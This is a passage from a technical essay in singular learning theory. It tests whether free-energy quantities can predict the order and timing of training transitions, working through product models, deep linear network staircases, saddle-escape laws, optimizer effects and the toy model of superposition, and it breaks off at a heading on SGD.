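Every learning coefficient also stays the same. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, prove that the local learning coefficient doesn't change under any smooth and smoothly invertible change of variables. The reason is simple for this substitution, which shrinks all areas by the same factor of four and so doesn't change any exponent. An exponent defined by volumes around a saddle would also stay the same, if someone found the right definition.

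Transforming every quantity along with the parameters takes care in practice. In *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) estimated the logarithm of the normalizing integral for a trained network at about −213. After they switched to weight normalization (separate parameters for the length and direction of the weights), a naive recalculation gave about −227, although the network fit the data identically. The gap disappears when the calculation follows the transformation rules.

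### What order the posterior follows

To compare orders one needs to know when the posterior learns each feature. Suppose the prior makes $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma=0.1$. The prior density of a product $p$ then falls off roughly like $e^{-|p|/\sigma^2}$. Multiply by $e^{-n(s-p)^2/2}$, with expected loss in place of empirical loss, and complete the square. Once a feature is well clear of zero, its posterior is close to a Gaussian with mean

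$$s-\frac{1}{n\sigma^2} = s-\frac{100}{n}.$$

So the posterior mean gets halfway to $s$ at about $n=2/(s\sigma^2)$. Integrating with the exact prior density of the product gives about 200 samples for the first feature and 410 for the second. (This is a gradual shift and not a swap between two phases in the strict sense, because the unlearned state is a saddle and not a minimum. It still puts the features in a definite order.)

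| Case | Halfway time, gradient flow | Halfway sample size, posterior |
|---|---|---|
| First feature, $s=1$ | 4.61 | 200 |
| Second feature, $s=0.5$ | 8.52 | 410 |
| Second feature, rescaled, prior carried along | 2.13 | 410 |
| Second feature, rescaled, fresh prior | 2.13 | 110 |

The second and third rows are the counterexample. The original and rescaled problems have the same loss, learning coefficient and multiplicity in every region, and even the same complete free energy in every region at every $n$, but gradient flow learns their features in different orders. Hence no theorem stated in free-energy quantities alone can determine the order of training transitions or, for the same reason, their timing. The theorem also needs a premise about how the optimizer turns a gradient into motion in a given set of coordinates.

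For gradient flow, that premise is a metric. Kristiadi and colleagues write the general flow as $d\theta/dt=-G(\theta)^{-1}\nabla L$, where the matrix $G$ defines distances between nearby parameters. Ordinary gradient flow takes $G$ to be the identity in whatever coordinates the programmer chose. In the coordinates $u$ and $v$, the transformed metric would be four times the identity, and using it would restore the halfway time of 8.52.

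The existence version of the conjecture survives all this, because it doesn't say which transition comes first.

### If practice fixes the parametrization

One could reply that the coordinates used in training are not arbitrary. The optimizer acts on the entries of the network's weight matrices, and a theorem could put an isotropic Gaussian prior on those same entries.

I think this reply rescues quite a lot, as the last row of the table suggests.

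There the second feature's rescaled weights get a new prior, again with standard deviation 0.1, instead of the transformed one. Switching to another smooth prior that is positive near the solutions does not change the learning coefficient, a fact that *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses in one of its proofs. Near a solution, the ratio of the new prior to the old one lies between two positive constants, so the switch can change the volume of near-optimal parameters only by a bounded factor, and only the constant term in Watanabe's expansion changes.

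But in this model the constant term determines the order. Minus the log prior density is higher at the balanced solution than at weights near zero, by $s/\sigma^2=100$ for the first feature and by 50 for the second. The fresh prior reduces the second difference to 12.5. The term $\lambda\log n$, with $\lambda=1/2$ for each feature, is only 2.6 at $n=200$. With the fresh prior, the posterior learns the second feature at about 110 samples, before it learns the first. Gradient flow learns them in the same order.

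The formulas show why the two now agree. With the same isotropic prior on whichever weights the optimizer trains,

$$n_{1/2} \approx \frac{2}{s\kappa^2\sigma^2}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s\kappa^2}\log\left(\frac{s}{p_0}-1\right).$$

The sample size and training time at which a feature is half learned are both inversely proportional to $s\kappa^2$, apart from a slowly varying logarithm. The ratio of sample size to training time is between 44 and 51 in all three cases, so the two are nearly proportional. This holds only for the halfway points, since at 90% learned the first feature's ratio is about 176. The agreement comes from tying the prior to the metric, not from the learning coefficients, which are equal throughout.

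The reply also works only if "standard" has one meaning. The neural tangent kernel parametrization is an alternative to the usual parametrization of a network, and it multiplies each layer's weights by a factor that depends on the width of the previous layer. Kristiadi and colleagues argue that the two are different models with different priors, not two descriptions of one model. The units of the data also matter. If someone records the second input in units that make its values four times larger, gradient flow on the ordinary weights speeds up by the same factor of four.

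### Other optimizers

Changing the optimizer can reverse the order of learning even when the weights, the data and the prior are fixed. Muon, which many developers now use for large networks, replaces each gradient matrix with one whose nonzero singular values all equal 1, and so discards the size of the gradient. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient flow with a simplified Muon on two-layer linear networks. Gradient flow learns strong patterns first, taking time proportional to $1/s$ for a pattern of strength $s$. Simplified Muon learns all patterns at the same speed and finishes the weak ones first, in time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$.

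In the two-feature example, simplified Muon moves every weight at speed 1 until its product reaches the target. The halfway times are $\sqrt{s/2}-\sqrt{p_0}$, or 0.70 for the first feature and 0.49 for the second. The posterior, with its 200 and 410 samples, doesn't depend on the weights' speed or these times.

Dragutinović and colleagues also tested a nonlinear network on handwritten digits, with one added pixel in each image that revealed the label. The network began to use the pixel earlier when trained with Muon than with SGD, and in the end relied on it more. This is only one small task, but it suggests that the effect isn't confined to linear networks.

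*From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) shows that small-batch noise restores, on average, the dependence on gradient size that Muon removes, so features are again learned one by one. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) finds that, under ordinary SGD, position-dependent noise changes how long each transition takes but not the order. Adam falls somewhere between Muon and gradient descent. In the simplified version that Sabanayagam and Lucey analyze, its updates don't depend on gradient size while gradients are large, but it behaves like gradient descent once they drop below a small constant added for numerical stability.

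Natural gradient descent is a possible remedy for the dependence on weight scale, because it measures distance by changes in the model's predictions instead of changes in the weights. K-FAC is a practical approximation to it. For the undamped version, Sabanayagam and Lucey's equation in the two-layer case is $dp/dt=2(s-p)$. Both features then reach their halfway points at $t=\tfrac12\log 2\approx0.35$, without plateaus, so there is no order of learning to compare with the posterior's.

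*Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) shows that the natural gradient on the parameter space still depends on the parametrization when a model has more parameters than it needs. A product of two weights is such a model, since many pairs $(a,b)$ give the same $p$.

### Two singularities, two clocks

Suppose now that the parametrization and the prior are fixed and the optimizer is plain gradient flow. The timing version of the conjecture still needs its function $n(t)$. A natural way to find it is to match losses, pairing each time $t$ with the sample size at which the posterior's average excess loss equals the run's excess loss at $t$.

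Take the one-parameter loss $L=w^{2k}$ with a flat prior. The normalizing integral $\int e^{-nw^{2k}}dw$ is proportional to $n^{-1/(2k)}$, and minus the derivative of its logarithm is the posterior's mean excess loss,

$$\frac{1}{2kn} = \frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

(In Watanabe's theorem, as Levine states it, $\lambda/n$ is also the leading term of the expected error when one averages predictions over the posterior. That is a different quantity, computed with real, random data.)

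Gradient flow follows $dw/dt=-2kw^{2k-1}$. For $k\ge2$, integrating gives $w^{2k-2}\approx 1/(4k(k-1)t)$ at late times, so the loss is

$$L \approx \bigl(4k(k-1)\,t\bigr)^{-k/(k-1)}.$$

For $k=1$ the loss decays exponentially, as $w_0^2e^{-4t}$. Setting the two losses equal gives the clock for each singularity. Where the starting point matters, the last column uses $w_0=1$.

| Loss | $\lambda$ | Loss under gradient flow | Matching sample size | At $t=10$ |
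|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1/2 | $w_0^2e^{-4t}$ | $e^{4t}/(2w_0^2)$ | $1.2\times10^{17}$ |
| $w^4$ | 1/4 | $1/(64t^2)$ | $16t^2$ | 1,600 |
| $w^6$ | 1/6 | $1/(117.6\,t^{1.5})$ | $19.6\,t^{1.5}$ | 620 |

Both kinds of degenerate minimum can occur in one landscape. With $L=x^4+y^6$, the posterior's excess loss divides between $x$ and $y$ in the ratio 3 to 2 at every sample size. Under gradient flow the ratio is about $1.84/\sqrt{t}$, which is 0.18 at $t=100$ and keeps falling, so no sample size reproduces both parts of the loss at once.

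A learning-rate schedule can't fix this, because it speeds up or slows down learning in both directions together. Rescaling $x$ or $y$ changes the factors 16 and 19.6 but not the powers of $t$. If training time is proportional to the number of steps, the linear rule $n=B\cdot S$, which counts the examples SGD has used, doesn't match the losses for any $k$ either.

The product model has the same problem. A feature that is absent from the data has $s=0$, and its equation becomes $dp/dt=-2p^2$, so its loss decays like $1/(8t^2)$. The loss of a feature that is present decays like $e^{-4st}$. Both features have $\lambda=1/2$ and differ only in multiplicity, so even equal learning coefficients don't guarantee that losses decay at the same rate.

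This argument is weaker than the rescaling argument in one respect, because a timing theorem has to match transitions but not necessarily the losses between them. A theorem that didn't match the losses would need another rule for pairing times with sample sizes, and that rule would have to work for stages that end in different kinds of singularity.

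## Deep linear networks: initialization scale and plateaus at saddles

The two features of the last section are a small piece of a deep linear network, which multiplies its input $x$ by $L$ trainable matrices to output $W_L\cdots W_1x$. It computes only linear maps, but its loss is a polynomial in the weights with many saddles, and gradient flow can pass close to several of them in turn. Deep linear networks are a natural place to look for a theorem because they have a long sequence of training stages and learning coefficients that one can work out by hand.

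### A staircase of saddles

Take two layers and inputs whose coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1. If the target is a linear map with matrix $\Sigma$, the expected loss is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac12\|\Sigma-W_2W_1\|^2,$$

where the norm adds up the squares of all entries. The singular value decomposition splits $\Sigma$ into modes. Each mode links one input direction to one output direction, with a strength $s_i$ called its singular value. Number the modes so that $s_1>s_2>\dots$

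Suppose the network has learned exactly the first $k$ modes, its weights ignore all other input and output directions, and at least one hidden unit is idle. The gradients of the two layers are, up to sign,

$$W_2^\top(\Sigma-W_2W_1)\quad\text{and}\quad(\Sigma-W_2W_1)W_1^\top.$$

The error $\Sigma-W_2W_1$ contains only the unlearned modes, which these weights neither read nor write, so both gradients vanish. Now let the idle unit read mode $k+1$ with a small weight $a$ and write it with a small weight $b$. The loss changes by

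$$-s_{k+1}ab+\tfrac12a^2b^2,$$

which is negative when $a$ and $b$ are small and have the same sign, and positive when their signs differ. The point is therefore a saddle. The matrix $W_2W_1$ has rank $k$ there, and the loss is half the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values.

Gradient flow that starts from small weights passes near these saddles in order of increasing rank. In Saxe and colleagues' solution for aligned starting weights, each mode follows the logistic curve from the last section, so stronger modes rise earlier. Corlouer and colleagues describe a similar 2021 result by Arthur Jacot and colleagues, in which the flow stays near one saddle, then moves to the next, and the rank rises by one each time. When Corlouer and colleagues simulated a six-layer network, gradient descent learned the five target singular values in descending order. With two modes of strengths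 1 and 0.5, the loss is 0.625 on the first plateau, 0.125 on the second, and zero at the end.

### Changing only the starting size

The table uses the same two modes and balanced start as the last section and varies only the starting product $p_0$. The last column gives the time from when the stronger feature is 90% learned to when the weaker one is 10% learned, which is a fair measure of the plateau between them.

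| $p_0$ | Half learned, $s=1$ | Half learned, $s=0.5$ | Plateau between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 2.30 | 3.89 | none |
| $10^{-4}$ | 4.61 | 8.52 | 0.6 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 9.21 | 17.73 | 5.2 |

At $p_0=10^{-2}$ the weaker feature is 10% learned before the stronger one is half learned, so the loss curve has no step between them. Reducing $p_0$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$ roughly doubles both waiting times but doesn't change how long each rise takes, so the steps become clearer. In the small-initialization limit, with time measured in units of $\log(1/p_0)$, the halfway times approach $1/(2s)$, which is 0.5 for the stronger feature and 1 for the weaker. The duration of each rise approaches zero in these units, so the staircase becomes exact.

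Changing the initialization doesn't change the critical sample sizes, because the free energy doesn't depend on the starting point. In every row of the table, with the prior from the last section, the posterior is halfway to one feature at 200 samples and halfway to the other at 410.

The order of learning matches the posterior's throughout. The timing version of the conjecture fails unless the function $n(t)$ is allowed to depend on the starting size. For two layers, allowing this weakens the conjecture only slightly, because dividing $t$ by $\log(1/p_0)$ removes most of the dependence, but deeper networks need a different correction.

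### An escape-time law for deeper networks

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, give a law for the length of the first plateau. They start with a chain of single weights. The first $r$ weights begin at a small size $\varepsilon$, and the others stay near fixed values with product $\kappa$. If $\Gamma$ is the correlation between input and output, the small weights grow together at first according to

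$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\kappa\,\Gamma\,w^{r-1}.$$

The exponent is $r-1$ because the gradient of one small weight contains the product of the other $r-1$. With one small weight the growth has constant speed, with two it is exponential, and with three or more it is slower than exponential at first. Integrating up to a threshold of 0.1, with $\kappa=\Gamma=1$, gives these waiting times:

| Small layers | $\varepsilon=0.01$ | $\varepsilon=0.0001$ |
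|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 90 | 9,990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 50 million |

Their theorem extends the pattern to nonlinear networks with matrices in place of single weights. The escape time $\tau$ satisfies

$$\tau=\begin{cases}\Theta(1/\Gamma), & r=1,\\ \Theta(\log(1/\varepsilon)/\Gamma), & r=2,\\ \Theta(\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}/\Gamma), & r\ge3,\end{cases}\qquad \Gamma=\|\mathbb{E}[yx]\|,$$

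where $\Theta$ means "equal up to constant factors" as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The network has a single output $y$ and trains by gradient flow on squared error. Its activation function must be smooth and pass through zero with positive slope, as the hyperbolic tangent does. The inputs have mean zero and well-controlled moments, and $\Gamma$ must be positive, so the target needs some linear correlation with the input. The starting network must also have a small overlap of the right sign with the target's linear part. Escape here means that the small layers reach a fixed small size, so the law covers only the first departure.

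The main difficulty in the proof is showing that the small layers grow together. In a linear network, the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers stays constant, as $a^2-b^2$ does in the product model. Rawal and DeWeese derive an exact formula for how fast this difference changes when the activation $\sigma$ is nonlinear. The rate depends on $z\sigma'(z)-\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is a unit's input. This expression is tiny near the origin because $\sigma$ is almost linear there.

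Near the saddle, each layer's gradient is nearly rank one, so almost all the growth happens along a single path through the network. Two numbers then describe the escape: the strength of the first layer along that path, and the overlap of the network's output with the target. Each drives the growth of the other, and integrating this feedback gives the upper bound on the escape time. A separate limit on how fast the largest of the small layers can grow gives the lower bound.

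The law matters for the conjecture because $r$ describes only the starting weights. In a four-layer network, increasing the number of layers that start small from one to four lengthens the plateau from a constant to a length proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2}$, while the model, the data, the prior and every posterior stay the same. A formula for $n(t)$ therefore has to include the initial size of each layer as well as an overall scale.

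The experiments support the law. Rawal and DeWeese compared $\Gamma$ with other measures of signal strength across a set of teacher networks, fitting one constant for each measure. Predictions from $\Gamma$ were off by 0.8% on average, while those from three measures that ignore the angles between features were off by 38% to 49%. The law also predicted escape times on two standard image datasets, after one calibration run for each number of small layers.

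### Several features in one step

A further result in the same paper shows why angles matter. Suppose the target is a sum of several nonlinear features, each a function of one input direction. Near the saddle the network is almost linear, so the target affects its training only through the vector $\mathbb{E}[yx]$, to which every feature contributes. The network's overlaps with the features therefore grow together, in fixed ratios set by the target and the input covariance. If the features are perpendicular and the inputs have equal variance in all directions, these are the ratios of the features' amplitudes. The contributions of two features can also partly cancel, which makes $\Gamma$ smaller and the plateau longer.

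This is consistent with the staircase. A linear network with several outputs has a matrix of input-output correlations, with a separate growth rate for each singular value. With one output, the matrix has a single row and therefore one singular value, so even a linear network learns in one step. The theorem covers training only up to the first escape, and Rawal and DeWeese note that the nonlinear remainder of each feature could still produce separate stages later. But a theorem about the conjecture can't simply assign one training transition to each feature of the target.

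Even the part of such a theorem about training is incomplete for nonlinear networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) studies networks whose output grows by a factor $c^L$ when all weights grow by a factor $c$. If the weights start at size $\delta$, they remain of order $\delta$ for a time of order $\delta^{-(L-2)}$ while their direction settles. The paper proves similar behaviour near later saddles at which some hidden units have no incoming or outgoing weight. In its experiments, gradient descent then moved to another saddle of the same type, but there is still no proof that covers the whole of training, especially for deeper networks. More is known about two-layer networks. Levine cites a theorem of Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz for targets that depend on only a few inputs, in which the length of each plateau is determined by the number of inputs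 that the network must combine at once.

### Large starting weights

Large starting weights can remove the stages. In the lazy regime, as Kumar and Haupt describe it, the weights stay close to where they started and training is almost linear.

The product model shows the effect. Start both features with weights $a=10$ and $b=0$, so that both products are zero. Since $a^2-b^2$ stays at 100 and $b$ needs to reach only about 0.1, the equation for the product is very nearly

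$$\frac{dp}{dt}=100\,(s-p).$$

Both features are learned together, reaching their halfway points at $t=(\log 2)/100\approx0.007$ whatever their strengths. The loss falls along one smooth exponential, with no plateau. With the same narrow prior as before, the stronger feature still appears first in the posterior.

One could object that this comparison is unfair because the prior had a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts a starting weight of 10 at 100 standard deviations from its mean. If an engineer draws the starting weights from a Gaussian, the natural prior is that same Gaussian.

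### The prior's width as a counterpart

The width $\sigma$ of the prior is probably the best Bayesian counterpart of the starting size. To see what it does, find the single most probable pair of weights for one feature. With expected loss in place of empirical loss, this pair minimizes

$$\frac n2(s-ab)^2+\frac{a^2+b^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For a given product $p\ge0$, the sum $a^2+b^2$ is smallest when $a=b$, where it equals $2p$. It remains to minimize $\tfrac n2(s-p)^2+p/\sigma^2$, which gives

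$$p=s-\frac{1}{n\sigma^2}$$

if this is positive, and $p=0$ otherwise. The most probable network therefore ignores the feature until $n>1/(s\sigma^2)$. For $\sigma=0.1$ the thresholds are 100 samples for $s=1$ and 200 for $s=0.5$.

Two features of this match training well. The thresholds are proportional to $1/s$, and so are the training times, up to a logarithmic factor. A very wide prior removes the stages, as large initial weights do in training. With $\sigma=10$, for example, the thresholds are far below one sample.

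The scale itself enters in a different way. Set $\sigma^2=p_0$, so that a typical product under the prior is about as large as the starting product. When $p_0$ goes from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$, the threshold for the stronger feature rises from 10,000 samples to 100 million, while its halfway time in training only doubles. Eliminating $\sigma$ from the two formulas gives

$$n\approx\frac{e^{2st}}{s^2}.$$

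The strength $s$ is in the exponent, so the two features need different clocks as the scale changes.

The change is also continuous, with the most probable product growing from zero as $n$ passes the threshold. By contrast, a swap between two separate phases would produce a jump, and in the small-initialization limit of training, each feature appears all at once.

With three layers there is a jump. The quantity to minimize for equal weights $w$ is $\tfrac n2(s-w^3)^2+3w^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Near zero the penalty grows like $w^2$ but the gain in fit only like $w^3$, so $w=0$ remains a local minimum at every sample size. The nonzero minimum overtakes it at

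$$n=\frac{(2/s)^{4/3}}{\sigma^2},$$

where the product jumps from zero to exactly $s/2$. For $\sigma=0.1$ this happens at about 252 samples for $s=1$ and 635 for $s=0.5$. The order again agrees with training, but the ratio is 2.5, compared with 2 for the training times at small $\varepsilon$. The powers of the scale also differ: the sample size is proportional to $\sigma^{-2}$ and the training time to $\varepsilon^{-1}$. Both would be inverse squares for four layers, but for five or more the training time grows faster.

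So the prior's width reproduces the order of learning in these examples, and even a jump for three layers, but not the timing.

### The missing coefficient at a saddle

In a small ball around a saddle, the lowest loss occurs only on the edge, so the ball isn't a phase, and the learning coefficient on a plateau doesn't describe one.

The volume definition fails for the same reason, as Levine points out. Near $a=b=0$ the excess loss of one feature is

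$$-s\,ab+\tfrac12a^2b^2.$$

The loss minus its value at the saddle is negative wherever $a$ and $b$ are small and have the same sign, which is half of the neighbourhood. The volume of parameters that fit at least as well as the saddle, to within a tolerance, therefore doesn't shrink to zero as the tolerance does, so there is no exponent to measure.

In an open problem about deep linear networks that he calls "Opposing staircases", Levine asks whether the right invariant, a measure of complexity not yet identified, rises in steps as the loss falls in steps during training. One candidate he suggests is a two-sided exponent, which measures the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the saddle's, above or below.

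In the smallest possible network, which has one feature, the condition near the saddle is roughly $|ab|\le\varepsilon/s$. With $\delta=\varepsilon/s$, the integral from the first section gives an area of $4\delta+4\delta\log(1/\delta)$, so the exponent is 1, with multiplicity 2. At the learned solution $ab=s$, the loss is quadratic in one direction and flat in the other, so the exponent is 1/2, and the candidate falls as the loss falls.

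A more general problem with the candidate is that its exponent can't exceed 1 at any saddle. Near any saddle there are two small balls, one where the loss is lower than at the saddle and one where it is higher. Parallel line segments can join them, and along each segment the loss crosses the saddle's value. The loss has bounded slope, so it stays within $\varepsilon$ of that value over a length of at least a constant times $\varepsilon$. Adding up these lengths across the segments gives a volume of at least a constant times $\varepsilon$. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) mentions a similar upper bound of 1 for the corresponding exponents over the complex numbers, which the real exponents can exceed.

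For the two-layer saddles above, the exponent is 1, because the term $-s_{k+1}ab$ limits the volume to order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ regardless of the other weights. The candidate therefore has the same value on every plateau and changes only when the run reaches a minimum. Levine's problem remains open, since the problem is to find the right invariant and this one was only a suggested possibility.

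He also proposes running Lau and colleagues' estimator of the local learning coefficient along a simulated staircase. The estimator compares the average loss of samples drawn near a point with the loss at the point itself. At a saddle, some samples will drift to points with lower loss, so the estimate can be negative.

### Coefficients for targets of lower rank

Another way around the problem is to give the plateau at rank $k$ the learning coefficient of a network whose target really has rank $k$. For one feature, the plateau at $p=0$ would then get the coefficient of the loss $\tfrac12a^2b^2$, which is 1/2 with multiplicity 2. The learned feature has 1/2 with multiplicity 1. Since the coefficients are equal, only the $\log\log n$ term of Watanabe's expansion favours the unlearned state:

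$$F_n(\text{learned})-F_n(\text{unlearned})\approx-\frac{ns^2}{2}+\log\log n.$$

For $s=1$ and $s=0.5$ this is negative at every $n\ge2$, so the formula has no swap, even though gradient flow from a small initialization has a long plateau before it learns each feature. For $s=0.1$ it crosses zero near $n=354$, but the $\log\log n$ term is only about 1.8 there, no larger than the constants the formula leaves out. So a training plateau need not have a phase of its own in the free-energy formula, even after this substitution.

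In larger networks, the coefficient does depend on the rank. Statisticians call the two-layer model reduced-rank regression. According to *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024), Aoyagi and Watanabe determined its coefficient for all sizes and ranks in 2005. For $4\times4$ matrices with four hidden units, counting equations gives the values. At an ordinary point of the set of perfect solutions, each independent equation that defines the set adds a squared term to the loss, which adds 1/2 to $\lambda$.

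Suppose the target has rank $r$. Matching it fixes $r(8-r)$ numbers, the dimension of the set of $4\times4$ matrices of that rank, and uses $r$ hidden units. The remaining $k=4-r$ units have an incoming $k\times k$ matrix $A$ and an outgoing $k\times k$ matrix $B$, whose product $BA$ must be zero. Requiring $A$ to have rank $j$ imposes $(k-j)^2$ equations. $B$ must then vanish on the $j$-dimensional image of $A$, which imposes $kj$ more. The $j$ that requires the fewest equations in total determines $\lambda$.

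| True rank | Equations, learned part | Equations, idle block | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

The multiplicity is 2 where two values of $j$ tie for the minimum, as with the two crossing lines of $a^2b^2$. A separate estimate of the volume, based on how small each singular value of $A$ is, gives the same exponents where different parts of the solution set meet. As a partial check, for three inputs, four outputs, three hidden units and a target of rank 3, the number of equations in the first column is $3\times4=12$, so $\lambda=6$, which matches the value that *Learning under Singularity* (2024) obtains from Aoyagi's formula.

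The sequence 6, 7, 7.5, 8, 8 looks like the rising staircase Levine describes. But it belongs to five different targets, and a training run has only one. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) explains that Aoyagi's later calculation for deep linear networks assumes a true linear map of rank $r$ which the network can represent exactly. The count above makes the same assumption. To see what it leaves out on a plateau, write $P=W_2W_1$ and let $T_k$ be the first $k$ modes of $\Sigma$. Then

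$$\tfrac12\|\Sigma-P\|^2=\tfrac12\|\Sigma-T_k\|^2+\tfrac12\|P-T_k\|^2-\langle\Sigma-T_k,\,P-T_k\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets multiply matching entries and add them up. The first term on the right is constant, and the table's coefficients describe the second. The third vanishes everywhere only if $\Sigma=T_k$, so that no modes are left to learn. On a plateau some modes do remain, and the third term takes both signs and makes the point a saddle. For one feature it is the term $-s\,ab$, which is much larger near the saddle than $\tfrac12a^2b^2$.

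Even if one puts the table's values into the free-energy formula, the posterior doesn't follow the training sequence. Take singular values 0.1, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. Gradient flow from a small enough aligned and balanced start has a plateau at each of the ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3. With only the loss and the $\lambda\log n$ term, the posterior's leading rank goes from 0 to 2 at about 1,313 samples and from 2 to 4 at about 1,392, so ranks 1 and 3 never lead. The $\log\log n$ term is about 2 at these sample sizes and favours ranks 1 and 3. With that term included, the leading rank goes from 0 to 1 at about 994 samples, to 3 at about 1,457 and to 4 at about 2,576, so rank 2 never leads.

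## The toy model of superposition: both sequences measured

Deep linear networks are simple enough to analyze on paper. In 2023, Chen and colleagues made the founding comparison between posterior transitions and training transitions by measuring both sequences in a small nonlinear network. They sampled posteriors at a range of sample sizes, trained the same model with SGD, and matched the results of both to one list of critical points.

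The model is an autoencoder, a network that tries to reproduce its input. It receives six numbers, compresses them to two, and expands them again. Interpretability researchers had introduced it in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Its output is

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $W$ has two rows and six columns, so each feature $i$ has an arrow $W_i$ in the plane, as well as a bias $b_i$. That makes 18 parameters. Every input has exactly one active feature, with a size drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the loss is the average squared error.

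If feature $j$ is active with size $x_j$, output $i$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j\,x_j+b_i)$. Two arrows less than a right angle apart therefore interfere. A negative bias suppresses the interference but also distorts the feature's own output.

### Polygons as critical points

Chen and colleagues derived a closed formula for the expected loss and proved that several regular polygons are critical points. In the 6-gon, six arrows of length 1.32 point in evenly spaced directions, and every bias is −0.62. The 5-gon has five arrows of length 1.17 with biases of −0.28, and it leaves out the sixth feature. The 4-gon has four arrows of length 1 at right angles, and it reproduces four features perfectly and leaves out the other two.

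The other critical points in their list are variants of these. They are easiest to describe by what happens to each feature:

- A *represented* feature has a working arrow in the polygon.
- A *silent* feature has an output of zero for every input.
- A *guessed* feature has an arrow of length zero and a bias of 1/12, so the network always outputs 1/12 for it.

A silent feature adds 1/18 to the loss, because it is active in a sixth of the inputs and its mean squared size is 1/3. A constant guess $b$ changes this to $\tfrac1{18}-\tfrac b6+b^2$, which is smallest at $b=\tfrac1{12}$ and saves 1/144. Represented features cost nothing in the 4-gon and its variants, so the loss of any of them is

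$$\frac{8\times\text{silent}+7\times\text{guessed}}{144}.$$

The paper's labels give the number of corners, with a plus for each guessed feature and a minus for each 4-gon corner whose feature is silent. The $4^{++-}$-gon, for example, has three represented features, two guessed features and one silent feature. For six inputs, the paper lists 18 families: 15 kinds of 4-gon, the 5-gon, the $5^+$-gon and the 6-gon. It doesn't claim that the list is complete.

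In a 6-gon, rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged, and the other 17 of the 18 directions raise it, so the learning coefficient is $\lambda=17/2=8.5$. In the 5-gon, small changes to the silent feature's arrow and bias also leave the loss unchanged. That removes three more directions from the count, so $\lambda=14/2=7$.

The count doesn't work for 4-gons, where the second derivative of the loss depends on the direction of approach. With only four inputs, the coefficient of the 4-gon is 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5 on different sides of the same point. The loss is not real-analytic there, so Watanabe's theorem doesn't cover these phases, and with six inputs their coefficients are known only from estimates.

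### The posterior's change from 5-gon to 6-gon

The prior is a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. Chen and colleagues use half the squared length of the parameter vector as the constant term in a phase's free energy. This is the prior's penalty on that phase's polygon.

| Phase | $\lambda$ | Loss | Prior constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.62 |
| $5^+$-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.63 |
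| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.38 |

The 5-gon and the 6-gon are level when

$$-0.02055\,n+1.5\log n+2.75=0,$$

which gives a critical sample size of 601. According to the formula, the odds go from 9:1 for the 5-gon at about $n=477$ to 9:1 for the 6-gon at about $n=721$.

This was checked with posterior samples drawn by a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which explores a distribution by a long random walk. Ten datasets were generated for each sample size, and six chains of 5,000 steps were run on each dataset, with every tenth step kept. Each posterior sample was classified by the number of corners its arrows formed and the number of positive biases, and clusters of samples were then inspected to confirm that they lay near the polygons. The leading phase changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at a sample size between 600 and 700. With five inputs, there was a similar change from the 4-gon to the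 5-gon. As the formula also predicts, the $4^+$-gon never led there, although its loss is lower than the 4-gon's.

This is good evidence that posterior transitions occur at moderate sample sizes between phases one can name in advance. The close numerical match is weaker evidence for the formula, because the prediction is sensitive to terms the formula omits. Near the crossing, adding one unit to the constant delays the swap by about 55 samples. Without the prior constant, the predicted swap would be at 445 samples. The constant also omits the curvature of the loss and the size of the flat directions, and such terms totaled 5.5 units in the two-valley example.

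Sampling noise is of similar size. For one particular 5-gon and 6-gon, integrating over the input distribution gives a standard deviation of about 4 between datasets for the difference in total loss over 601 samples. This is equivalent to a shift of more than 200 samples. The 5-gon phase also contains versions that leave out different features. The posterior can concentrate on the version whose missing feature is rare in the dataset, which delays the swap further.

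The losses may also be off by a factor of two. The paper's likelihood is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12\|x-f(x)\|^2)$, so a sample's loss is half its squared error, but the table lists whole squared errors. With halved losses, the formula puts the swap at about 1,317. Either the sampler used the whole squared error, or the missing constants happened to make up a difference of about six units. The same doubt applies to the other critical sizes below.

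Sampling gives a usable picture only within a limited range of $n$. Below about $n=400$ the posterior is spread out, many sampled points lie far from any polygon, and the authors warn against reading much into the phase shares. At $n=4000$ the chains got stuck. Most began in the $5^+$-gon and rarely left, and only one reached the 6-gon.

### What SGD did

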